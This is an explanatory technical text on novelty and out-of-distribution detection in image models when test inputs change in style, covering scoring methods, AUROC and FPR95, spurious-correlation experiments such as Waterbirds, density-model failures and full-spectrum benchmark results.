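# Novelty and out-of-distribution detection when test inputs change in style

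## Style shift and how novelty detectors are trained and scored

Novelty detection means distinguishing familiar kinds of input from new ones after training only on familiar examples. A detector trained on photographs of fruit should flag a picture of a laptop but accept a pencil sketch of a banana, because the sketch still shows a fruit. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, with real images and paintings in the training set and a sketched banana at test time. Detectors often fail in such cases because their scores respond to the pencil strokes as well as the object. The same problem can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives from sunshine into rain.

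An in-distribution (ID) sample has content that belongs to the classes, or to the normal condition, present in training, whatever its style. An out-of-distribution (OOD) sample has new content, and the detector should flag it. Core features are the properties that determine whether a sample is ID or OOD. For the fruit detector, these are roughly the shape and parts of the object. Style features can vary without changing the decision. In this example, they include lighting, background and drawing technique. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) states that for an image X with core features X_C and style features X_E, an ideal detector's score S should satisfy S(X) = S(X_C), so that X_E has no influence on the score.

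Which features are core depends on the task. Smeu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car driving across a continent. Houses in an unfamiliar style should not change how it drives, but an unfamiliar type of intersection should make it hand control to the driver. For a system that catalogues architecture, the features of the houses would be core.

A style shift is a change in style features between training and test data while the core features keep their meaning. It is one kind of covariate shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define covariate shift in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that does not change the probability of each label given the input, P(C|X). Adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to fool a network, are another kind of covariate shift.

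Content and style can change separately, and Wang and colleagues draw them as two axes of one chart. Crossing the axes gives four kinds of test input:

| | Familiar style (photograph) | New style (sketch) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content (banana) | ID: accept | Style-shifted ID: accept |
| New content (laptop) | OOD: flag | Style-shifted OOD: flag |

Papers often shorten the two entries on the right to csID and csOOD, where "cs" stands for "covariate-shifted". Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, point out that in practice the two tend to appear together, because a change in the weather affects every object in view, known or unknown. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, a detector that relies on style flags the sketched banana and misses the photographed laptop, because the laptop picture resembles the training photographs. They call a detector's results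 on test data in the training style its standard performance, and its results on data in a different style its robust performance. Some researchers dispute the table's assumption that a detector should ignore a change of style.

### Novelty, anomaly and OOD detection

Researchers in several fields study this problem under different names. Novelty detection, as Smeu and colleagues use the term, looks only for new content and does not use class labels. The training set may contain apples, pears and bananas, but the detector treats them as a single normal group.

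Anomaly detection is broader than novelty detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides it into a semantic branch, which has the same goal as novelty detection, and a sensory branch, which looks for differences in appearance among objects of the same category. Factory inspection belongs to the sensory branch because a scratch on a metal part doesn't change the part's category. The distinction matters for style because an inspection system may have to examine the fine surface texture that a fruit detector can safely ignore.

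OOD detection usually starts with a classifier trained on labelled classes, which must reject unknown inputs while still classifying known ones correctly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses these labels to distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which starts with unlabelled normal samples. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection, but its tests usually hold out some classes from one dataset, while OOD tests take unknown inputs from other datasets.

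Papers don't use the word "novelty" consistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and reserves "novelty" for something like a new breed of horse. Under the usage in most novelty detection papers, a horse detector would have to accept the new breed as normal.

Evidence about style shift comes from all of these fields. Smeu and colleagues and Mirzaei and colleagues study novelty detection without labels. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, study industrial anomaly detection from normal images alone. Lee and colleagues test classifiers trained with class labels, as do Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large public benchmark. Class labels carry information about which differences between images matter, which an unlabelled training set lacks. Results from the labelled setting are therefore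 only suggestive for novelty detection.

### From an image to a score

Every detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. A higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. Some papers use the opposite sign, so a reader has to negate their scores before comparing them with others. Most detectors in this literature compute the score in one of four ways.

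Scoring novelty by classifier confidence requires a network that sorts images into labelled classes. The network outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple score, the negative of the largest probability. That probability is an unreliable measure of confidence because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67%; if the first logit rises to 4, it gets 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, the top class received 91% on average. The score is still somewhat useful for ranking images, because real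 digits usually receive an even higher probability. Later scores often use the logits directly. Wang and colleagues found that two of these tended to do best on standard small benchmarks, and they attribute this to the magnitude of the network's internal feature vector, which is usually smaller for unfamiliar images.

Distance-based detectors compare a new image with stored training examples. A pretrained network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every vector to length one and score a new image by the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored neighbour. They used k = 50 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The older Mahalanobis distance models each class as a Gaussian distribution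 and measures how far the input lies from the centre, but Sun and colleagues tested real features and found that they are not Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour distance needs no class labels, and Smeu and colleagues apply it to features from existing pretrained networks. For factory inspection, *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes PatchCore, a leading method that stores features of small image patches and keeps only a representative subset. Because it compares patches, it can detect a scratch on an otherwise flawless part.

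Reconstruction-based detectors learn to rebuild their input. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image to a short code and then tries to restore the image from that code. If it was trained only on normal images, it should restore normal regions well and anomalous ones badly, so the pixel difference between the original and the copy is used as the score. This assumption is weak because deep networks can generalise so well that they restore the anomalies too, as Deng and Li (2022) note in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*. The score then stays low and the detector misses them. *ProCon* (2026) describes the same shortcut in models that reconstruct several product categories at once. Style can cause the opposite error, because a network trained only to rebuild photographs may copy a sketched banana poorly and give it a high score even when bananas are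 normal.

Teacher-student detectors compare features rather than pixels. The teacher is a network with fixed weights, pretrained on a large image collection. The student is trained only on normal images to reproduce the teacher's features. According to *BUSSARD* (2026), the student may be able to imitate the teacher only on that kind of data, so a large difference between the two suggests an anomaly. Deng and Li compute the difference at each location in the image as one minus the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. They add up the difference maps from several depths of the network, since shallow layers respond to colour, edges and texture and deep layers respond to larger structures. They score the whole image by the highest value in the combined map, because a small defect would disappear in the average.

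This design can fail in a similar way to reconstruction, because a student with the same architecture and input as its teacher sometimes copies it well even on anomalies. Deng and Li address this by giving the student only a compressed code of the teacher's features and training it to reconstruct them. The code can hold normal patterns but tends to lose unusual ones.

The residual is the difference between an input's features and the features expected of a normal input. The expected features come from the student in a teacher-student detector, and can come from the nearest stored normal example in a distance-based one. When the feature vectors have length one, the squared length of the residual is twice Deng and Li's score, so the two measures rank inputs identically. Cao and colleagues stress that a change in imaging conditions can produce as large a residual as a defect does.

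### AUROC, FPR95 and the threshold

Researchers compare detectors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD samples that a detector catches against the share of ID samples that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD sample scores higher than a randomly chosen ID sample. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect ordering gets 100%.

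Suppose the fruit detector gives a photographed apple a score of 1, a photographed pear 2, and the sketched banana 6. It gives a photographed laptop 4 and a sketched laptop 7. The three ID samples and two OOD samples make six pairs, and the OOD sample scores higher in all but one. In that pair, the sketched banana, which has familiar content in a new style, scores higher than the photographed laptop, which has new content in a familiar style. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%.

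FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a true-positive rate of 95%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that papers disagree about which class is positive, and that the resulting figures are really different metrics. Zhang and colleagues count OOD samples as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID samples wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD samples. Sun and colleagues count ID samples as positive, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD samples that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the ID samples. With only five pictures, 95% has to mean all of them. To catch both laptops the fruit detector must flag everything from 4 upwards, which includes one fruit of three, or 33%. To accept all three fruits it must let everything up to 6 pass, which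 includes one laptop of two, or 50%. (AUROC comes out the same under either convention, provided that the scores change sign along with the labels.)

A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, applied to a network trained as an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, averaged an AUROC of 94.6% over five OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it also accepted 29% of the OOD images.

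AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. For the five pictures, a threshold of 3 catches both laptops but raises one false alarm, and a threshold of 6.5 raises no false alarm but misses a laptop. The AUROC is 83% in both cases. Someone who deploys a detector has to choose one threshold in advance, normally from ID data alone, because the OOD inputs are unknown. Benchmarks are less strict. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observe that even metrics computed at a fixed threshold often use a different one for each OOD dataset.

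One study measured how detectors performed at a single threshold. The first detector, ODIN, is a refinement of softmax confidence and was used on a CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, which contains everyday objects, and 11.4% of those from LSUN, which contains scenes. It missed 50.9% of the images from SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, although its AUROC there was 89.9%. A second detector, SNGP, missed 5.0% of the SVHN images at the same false-alarm rate.

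Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional metric, the area under the threshold curve, which averages both error rates over all thresholds. It is lower, and therefore better, when ID and OOD scores are widely separated. This metric can reverse a ranking based on AUROC. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a better AUROC than SNGP (99.1% against 97.4%), but SNGP has the better area under the threshold curve (26.4% against 33.6%). The new metric also has a weakness, which is that rescaling the scores changes its value.

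Style shift makes choosing a threshold even harder. Suppose a change of lighting adds 5 to all five scores in the fruit example. The order of the pictures stays the same, so the AUROC is still 83%, but a threshold of 3 now flags every picture, including the plain photographs of the apple and the pear. Such a uniform change can affect AUROC only if the test set mixes images from before and after it.

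## Why a detector trained only on normal data learns style

The training set in the earlier example contains only photographs of fruit, so normal inputs could equally well be pictures of fruit, photographs of anything, or photographs of fruit. A sketched banana marked as normal would rule out the last two descriptions, and a photographed laptop marked as OOD would rule out "photographs of anything". The training set contains neither picture, so further training on it cannot settle which description is right.

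The detector gives a high score to any input that differs from its training samples, whether the difference is in style, as with a sketch, or in the kind of object, as with a laptop. How much each difference raises the score depends on factors other than the training data, such as the pretrained network's features and the scoring formula.

A detector can learn from normal data which properties are free to vary. If the training set contains red apples, green pears and yellow bananas, a new colour should add little to the novelty score. But the data don't show why the other properties stayed constant. Some of them define what a fruit is, while others happened not to vary in the pictures collected. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a detector trained on such data comes to rely on the dominant style, for example by treating a visible skull as a sign of a healthy brain because every training scan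 shows one.

With extra information, a detector can learn to separate style from content. Smeu and colleagues train on several environments that each show normal content in a different style, and they treat whatever changes between environments as style, since it is probably irrelevant to the task. Class labels also help, but only with style that doesn't correlate with the class. If every picture is a photograph, photographic texture can't distinguish apples from pears, so training doesn't reward the network for detecting it. But if most of the pears and few of the apples lie on kitchen tables, training does reward the network for detecting tables.

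### The causal graph

Mirzaei and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. Content C produces the core features X_C of an image, and the environment E produces its style features X_E. Nobody observes C or E directly. A function ψ combines the two sets of features into the image, X = ψ(X_C, X_E). The label Y, which is either ID or OOD, depends on X_C alone.

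A hidden common cause U affects both content and environment. In a collection of bird photographs, U might be the place where the photographer stood, since a lake supplies both the ducks and the water behind them. This creates a path between style and label:

X_E ← E ← U → C → X_C → Y

Style does not affect the label but is correlated with it. For example, a detector can use water in the background to identify a bird as a duck, but this fails in a photo of a duck on a lawn.

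A developer can weaken the path in three ways. If the environment of each training sample is known, the detector can compare samples across environments. Otherwise, the developer can change X_E directly, for example by altering the colours of a normal image and keeping its label. This weakens the arrow from E to X_E, but only for the kinds of style that the alterations imitate. The developer can also change X_C by damaging the object in a normal image, leaving the rest alone and labelling the result OOD, so that the training set contains pairs of images with the same style and different labels. Mirzaei and colleagues combine the last two methods and concede that the resulting independence of style and label may be only "near-ideal".

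The graph describes deployment better than it describes the training set. All the training samples are normal, so Y has a single value there, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The association arises because detectors give high scores to any region without training samples. The failure therefore doesn't require a common cause. For example, a factory that photographs every part under one lamp holds E fixed, so a detector trained on those photographs has no basis for ignoring a new lamp, even if lamps and defects are unrelated.

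### A numerical example

Suppose a detector measures one core feature c and one style feature s. Both average zero on normal training images and vary independently, following normal distributions. The core feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the style feature, which hardly changed during training, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A common way to combine them is to divide each squared deviation by its variance:

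score = c² + s²/0.01

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. A reasonable threshold is 9.21, because 99% of normal images in the training style score below it.

| Input | c | s | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, old style | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| Familiar object, new style | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | flag (wrong) |
| Clear novelty, old style | 4 | 0 | 16 | flag |
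| Clear novelty, new style | 4 | 0.5 | 41 | flag |
| Mild novelty, old style | 3 | 0 | 9 | accept (wrong) |

The change of style produced the higher score, even though the style feature moved by only 0.5 and the core feature by 4, because dividing by the variance gives squared style change 100 times the weight of squared core change. The less a style varied in training, the more any change in it raises the score. If the training images had come from more varied conditions, so that s had a standard deviation of 0.5, the familiar object in the new style would score 1 and the clear novelty would still score 16.

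A change of style can damage the threshold, the ranking or both. Suppose a new lamp gives every image s = 0.5. All scores rise by 25, so the ranking within the new style stays the same, but the detector flags everything. Raising the threshold by 25, to 34.21, would fix this, because the familiar object would pass and the novel object, at 41, would still be flagged. The fix depends on s being identical in every image. If s keeps its old spread of 0.1 around the new value, the same change of lamp raises scores by different amounts, because the score squares the deviation. Images one standard deviation below and above the new value gain 16 and 36 points.

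The ranking reverses when the test set mixes old and new styles. The familiar object under the new lamp scores 25 and the clear novelty under the old lamp scores 16, so no threshold can accept the first and flag the second.

Style can also vary from one image to the next, for example with changes in the weather or a handheld camera. If s ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, style adds between 4 and 36 points to the score. The clear novelty's core feature adds only 16 points, so a familiar object at s = 0.6 scores 36 and outranks a clear novelty at s = 0.2, which scores 20. If s is spread evenly over the range, the AUROC for familiar objects at c = 0 against novelties at c = 4 falls from nearly 100% to 87%, and for novelties at c = 2 it falls from 97% to 62%. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the style term differs from image to image.

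The mild novelty in the last row of the table shows the opposite error. It scores 9 and passes as normal, although a detector that measured only c would have a 99% threshold of 6.63 and catch it. Every irrelevant feature adds ordinary variation to the score, which raises the threshold. With ten style features instead of one, the threshold rises to 24.7, and the detector misses about 44% of clear novelties at c = 4 even when the style hasn't changed.

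Other scores weight the features differently. Squared distance without division by the variance gives the familiar object in the new style 0.25 and the clear novelty 16, so it ranks them correctly. It fails when the change of style is large in the network's own units. Unlike c and s, real features can also be moved in overlapping directions by style changes and defects.

### Density models and low-level image statistics

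For a normal distribution, the score in the example, c² + s²/0.01, equals minus twice the logarithm of the probability density, plus a constant, so flagging high scores means flagging improbable inputs. A deep density model applies the same idea to whole images. It learns a density p(x) from the training images, and the detector flags inputs where p(x) is low. The model needs no class labels, and many researchers expected it to recognise unfamiliar images.

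Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density model often assigns higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a network that computes the density of an image exactly, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density of new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, and SVHN's images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, also assigned higher density to MNIST's handwritten digits (1.83) than to Fashion-MNIST images (2.96).

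The result also held for two other types of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the result with PixelCNNs on the same pairs of datasets. But it doesn't hold in both directions, because a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

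Nalisnick and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that SVHN pixels have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 pixels but a smaller variance. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at x is x²/2 below its peak. Training data with this distribution therefore average 0.5 below the peak. Other data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average only 0.125 below it, so they look more probable than the training data.

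For Glow, the researchers approximated the log density by a second-order expansion around the shared mean. The log density of an image has two parts, the density of the code that the network computes from it and a volume term for how much the network stretches space there. The first part was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term outweighed it. They therefore trained a restricted Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still came out ahead. In that restricted model, the expected advantage of SVHN is approximately

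(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the differences between the datasets' pixel variances in the red, green and blue channels. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the code. Since squares can't be negative, the approximation predicts an advantage for SVHN whatever the network learns. The derivation assumes equal means and covers only the restricted model, so it only partly explains the full model's behavior.

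Nalisnick and colleagues also isolated style more directly by moving the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast but keeps the objects. The density rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The paper concludes that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images show. Fog or a washed-out camera could therefore make such a detector score new content as more normal, and a high-contrast camera could make it score familiar content as less normal.

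Later work found the same preference for plain images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the favoured data as "simpler" than the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) estimated densities for a generative adversarial network, another kind of image generator, trained only on birds. Pictures of house numbers and single-colour images received higher densities than real bird photographs, and images with more variation within small patches, on average, received lower densities.

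Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) offer another explanation for the failure in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They point out that the region of highest density may contain almost none of the samples a model would generate. If 3,072 independent numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but a random sample almost always lies about 55 units away from that point. A blank image could be near such a point and have a high density but a negligible chance of occurring. On this explanation, the model may be sound, and the mistake is using low density as the test for novelty. The two explanations are compatible because data with unusually low variance lie closer to the dense centre than ordinary samples do.

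The features used to estimate density also affect which images are identified as outliers. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) compared density estimates based on pixels with estimates based on a deep network's features. With pixels, a model of CIFAR-10 assigned high density to MNIST digits and low density to many CIFAR-10 images. With deep features, the CIFAR-10 images had high density and the digits had low density. Both models were trained only on normal images, so the improvement came from the information about images already captured in the deep network's features.

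### Experiments with birds, faces and digits

The density experiments show that style affects scores, but they don't control how strongly style and content are correlated in training. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) varied this correlation in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The correlation r is the share of waterbirds that appear on water, which is also the share of landbirds that appear on land. At r = 0.5 the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, and at r = 0.9 it predicts the type correctly 90% of the time.

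The researchers used two kinds of OOD images. Spurious OOD images showed land or water without a bird, so they shared a background with the training data. Non-spurious OOD images had neither the birds nor the backgrounds of the training data and came from SVHN and the scene collections LSUN and iSUN. The researchers scored images by energy, which combines all the classifier's logits into one number. The table gives the FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID images. Each figure is the average of four runs.

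| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

Detection worsened as the correlation rose, and the empty landscapes were the hardest to detect at every level. Their AUROC fell from 88.5% to 79.8%. Their FPR95 rose from 60% to 74%, but with standard deviations of 12 to 13 percentage points across runs, this is only moderate evidence by itself. The increases of 30 points or more for the two scene collections are more convincing. They are also more surprising, because those images don't share the backgrounds the classifier had learned to rely on.

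In a test with coloured digits, errors rose more steadily as colour and digit became more correlated. The network learned to tell 0 from 1 on backgrounds of four colours, and the OOD images were other digits on the same colours. The detector accepted 5.4% of the OOD digits when colour and digit were unrelated, 13.5% at an intermediate correlation, and 30.5% when each digit appeared on its own two colours 90% of the time.

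Ming and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, to distinguish grey hair from other hair. About 83% of the people with grey hair were men, and about 83% of the others were women. They used photographs of bald men as the spurious OOD images, because these share the gender cue but show no hair to classify. The detector accepted 71% of them, compared with 6% to 19% of the non-spurious images. When the correlation was reduced from 0.8 to 0.7, the detector still accepted 70%, a difference within the variation between runs. These results support the claim that shared style makes OOD images hard to detect, but provide little evidence about the effect of the correlation's strength.

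The classifier's errors suggest that style was responsible. It labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. It also labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

Changing the score helped far more with non-spurious OOD images than with empty landscapes. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, softmax confidence accepted 47.5% of the non-spurious images, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.8%. For the empty landscapes, the rates were 74.7% and 69.4%. Even the best of the five scores, which compares products of the network's internal features with their training values, accepted 58.3% of the landscapes. Feature distances are large for images that look unlike the training set in every respect, but a familiar background keeps them small.

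Ming and colleagues also prove that such errors can survive training on several environments. They model the core and style features of two classes as normal distributions and let the style distributions differ between environments. If there are no more environments than style features, and the average styles of the environments are linearly independent, some combination of style features predicts the class with the same reliability in all of them. Call its value v and its reliability β. A classifier can use v and still look perfectly consistent across environments. For an OOD input whose core features favour neither class, and with both classes equally common, it gives the first class a probability of

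1 / (1 + exp(−2βv))

With β = 1, an input that contains nothing from either class gets an appropriately uncertain probability of 50% if its style value v is 0, but 95% if v is 1.5. During training, the style shortcut may even work better than the core features, because style can separate the known classes more accurately.

### Later replications

Other researchers have adopted these tests. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) uses the same birds and faces, with correlations of about 0.9 and 0.8. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader replication with 11 existing detectors and five datasets. Raising the Waterbirds correlation from 50% to 90% again generally made detection worse, more so for scores based on the classifier's output than for scores based on features.

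Some of the output-based scores did worse than chance. UrbanCars, one of the five datasets, shows city and country cars against matching backgrounds, with a matching object beside each car. Its OOD images contain the background and the object without the car. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 38.5% there, so scenes without cars usually got higher confidence than test images with cars. Zohrabi and colleagues attribute this to how softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. A country scene without a car lies well inside the classifier's region for country cars, so it gets high confidence. A city car in the countryside is an ID image, but its cues conflict, so it lies near the boundary and gets low confidence.

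Zohrabi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on the Waterbirds data generally made detection worse, particularly for feature-based scores. Without fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 98.6% on Waterbirds at 90% correlation, compared with 62.3% for softmax confidence. This fits the idea that a network learns the shortcut while training on the correlated data.

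The 98.6% may overstate how well the method works, though, because the OOD images in Waterbirds contain no bird, and a general-purpose network probably encodes whether an image contains one. Animals MetaCoCo, another of the datasets, is closer to ordinary novelty detection. It contains 26 kinds of animal on eight types of background, and each test holds out two kinds as OOD. Nearest-neighbour distance and softmax confidence both reached 79.7% on this dataset.

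### What carries over to training without labels

In all of these labelled experiments, style is correlated with one known class rather than another, and training rewards the network for using that correlation. A novelty detector has only one normal group and gets no such reward, so the relation between r and the error rate doesn't transfer to it directly. Even at r = 0.5, where the background doesn't help a bird classifier, a detector without labels may still measure how unusual the background is.

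The finding about shared style transfers better, because an OOD image with a familiar background lies closer to the training data than one with an unfamiliar background, whether or not the data is labelled. But these tests mostly measure how many OOD images a detector misses. They don't separately measure the other error, which is rejecting familiar content in a style absent from training.

Mirzaei and colleagues used Waterbirds to test novelty detection, with landbirds as the normal class and waterbirds as OOD. The training set contained 3,420 landbirds on land and 180 on water. They compared 11 detectors, including their own, first with both kinds of bird on land and then with both on water. AUROC fell in every case, but only by 0.6 to 8.8 percentage points. One of the best, a teacher-student detector called Transformaly, went from 81.0% to 79.3%. Several others were already close to chance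 on land, so their scores had little room to fall.

The numerical example suggests why the falls were so small. Both kinds of bird in the second test stand on water, so the background raises the scores of both and may leave their order mostly unchanged. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would not show whether the threshold had failed completely. A test that compared landbirds on water with waterbirds on land would show whether the ranking reverses.

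Smeu and colleagues came closer to repeating Ming's experiment without labels. Their synthetic dataset, COCOShift, consists of objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto landscapes. They varied the link between normal objects and particular landscapes from 50%, which is balanced, to 95%, and tested on kinds of landscape absent from training. They report results for methods that discard some features before detection. As the link grew stronger, all of these methods got worse except their own, which uses the known environments to choose which features to discard. Because these methods all discard features, the results are only indirect evidence about detectors that keep them all.

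The choice of pretrained network made a large difference in the same experiment. At the 95% level, a nearest-neighbour detector using all the features of ResNet-18, a small network trained to classify photographs, had an AUROC of 79.8%. With features from CLIP, a larger network trained on images and their captions, the AUROC was 94.5%. The normal images were the same in both cases, so CLIP's features must have contained better information about which differences matter.

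A few normal samples in a second style can also supply some of that information. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the normal training images with normal images in the test style, without labeling the style of any image. They used two sets of factory images with altered backgrounds and one set of street scenes, where the second style came from a video game. They tested four existing detectors on each dataset and compared the results with training on the first style alone. At 20%, AUROC in the second style rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For the teacher-student detector ReContrast on one of the factory sets, it rose from 48.2% to 60.2%. At 5%, however, AUROC fell in 11 of the 12. The argument about missing variation doesn't predict that fall, and the results don't include any measure of variation between runs.

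## What benchmarks count as an error, and how far detectors fall

Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should accept or flag a familiar object in a new style. Researchers use three main protocols. Full-spectrum detection adds style-shifted in-distribution (ID) images to the ordinary ID images but keeps the out-of-distribution (OOD) images in their usual style. A two-sided test includes style-shifted images in both the ID and OOD sets. In a shift-detection test, the detector should flag style-shifted images, even when they show familiar objects.

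The numerical example in the previous section shows how much depends on this choice. The detector there scored a familiar object 0 in the old style and 25 in the new one, and a clear novelty 16 and 41. A second detector that measured only the core feature would score the familiar object 0 and the novelty 16 in either style. The table shows each detector's AUROC, with ties counted as half.

| Test | Should accept | Should flag | Style-sensitive detector | Content-only detector |
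|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar, old style | Novel, old style | 100% | 100% |
| Full-spectrum | Familiar, both styles | Novel, old style | 50% | 100% |
| Two-sided | Familiar, both styles | Novel, both styles | 75% | 100% |
| Shift detection | Familiar, old style | Familiar, new style | 100% | 50% |

Both detectors score the same on the standard test. The style-sensitive one does better on the two-sided test than on the full-spectrum test because it ranks the novel object in the new style above everything else. This partly makes up for ranking the familiar object in the new style above the novel object in the old style.

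### Full-spectrum scores

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced the first of these protocols because researchers disagreed on how to treat style shifts. Some left shifted images out of their tests, and others counted them as OOD. The paper argues that counting them as OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training distribution.

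The paper's DIGITS benchmark starts with a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The detector must accept SVHN's photographed house numbers, which are digits in a very different style, and reject Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, which have the same kind of background as MNIST. A detector using the energy score accepted all the groups, including the OOD images. A second benchmark uses CIFAR-10's everyday objects, and a third treats chest X-rays from other hospitals as ID. The paper also proposes a score called SEM, which is meant to subtract the contribution of style.

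Zhang and colleagues applied the protocol on a larger scale in OpenOOD v1.5. Their ID images come from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard test uses 45,000 of them. The full-spectrum test adds 50,000 shifted images from three sources:

- ImageNet-R, with 30,000 paintings, sketches and other renderings of ImageNet objects
- ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, from which the researchers drew 10,000 images
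- ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 new photographs collected in the same way as the originals

Both tests use the same OOD images. The researchers divide them into near-OOD sets, which are hard to detect, and far-OOD sets, which are easier. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images.

Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points of near-OOD AUROC when the shifted images were counted as in-distribution. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near-OOD sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far-OOD sets. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into groups and classifies within each group, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

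These figures understate the problem because nearly half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test are still ordinary photographs. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of two others:

full-spectrum AUROC = (45 × AUROC for ordinary ID images + 50 × AUROC for shifted ID images) / 95

The last column of the next table gives the solution to this equation for the shifted images. Some of the full-spectrum scores come from a newer paper, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), which gives results for each OOD dataset. All figures are for near-OOD images.

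| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted ID images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 39% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 35% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1% | 51.8% | 34% |

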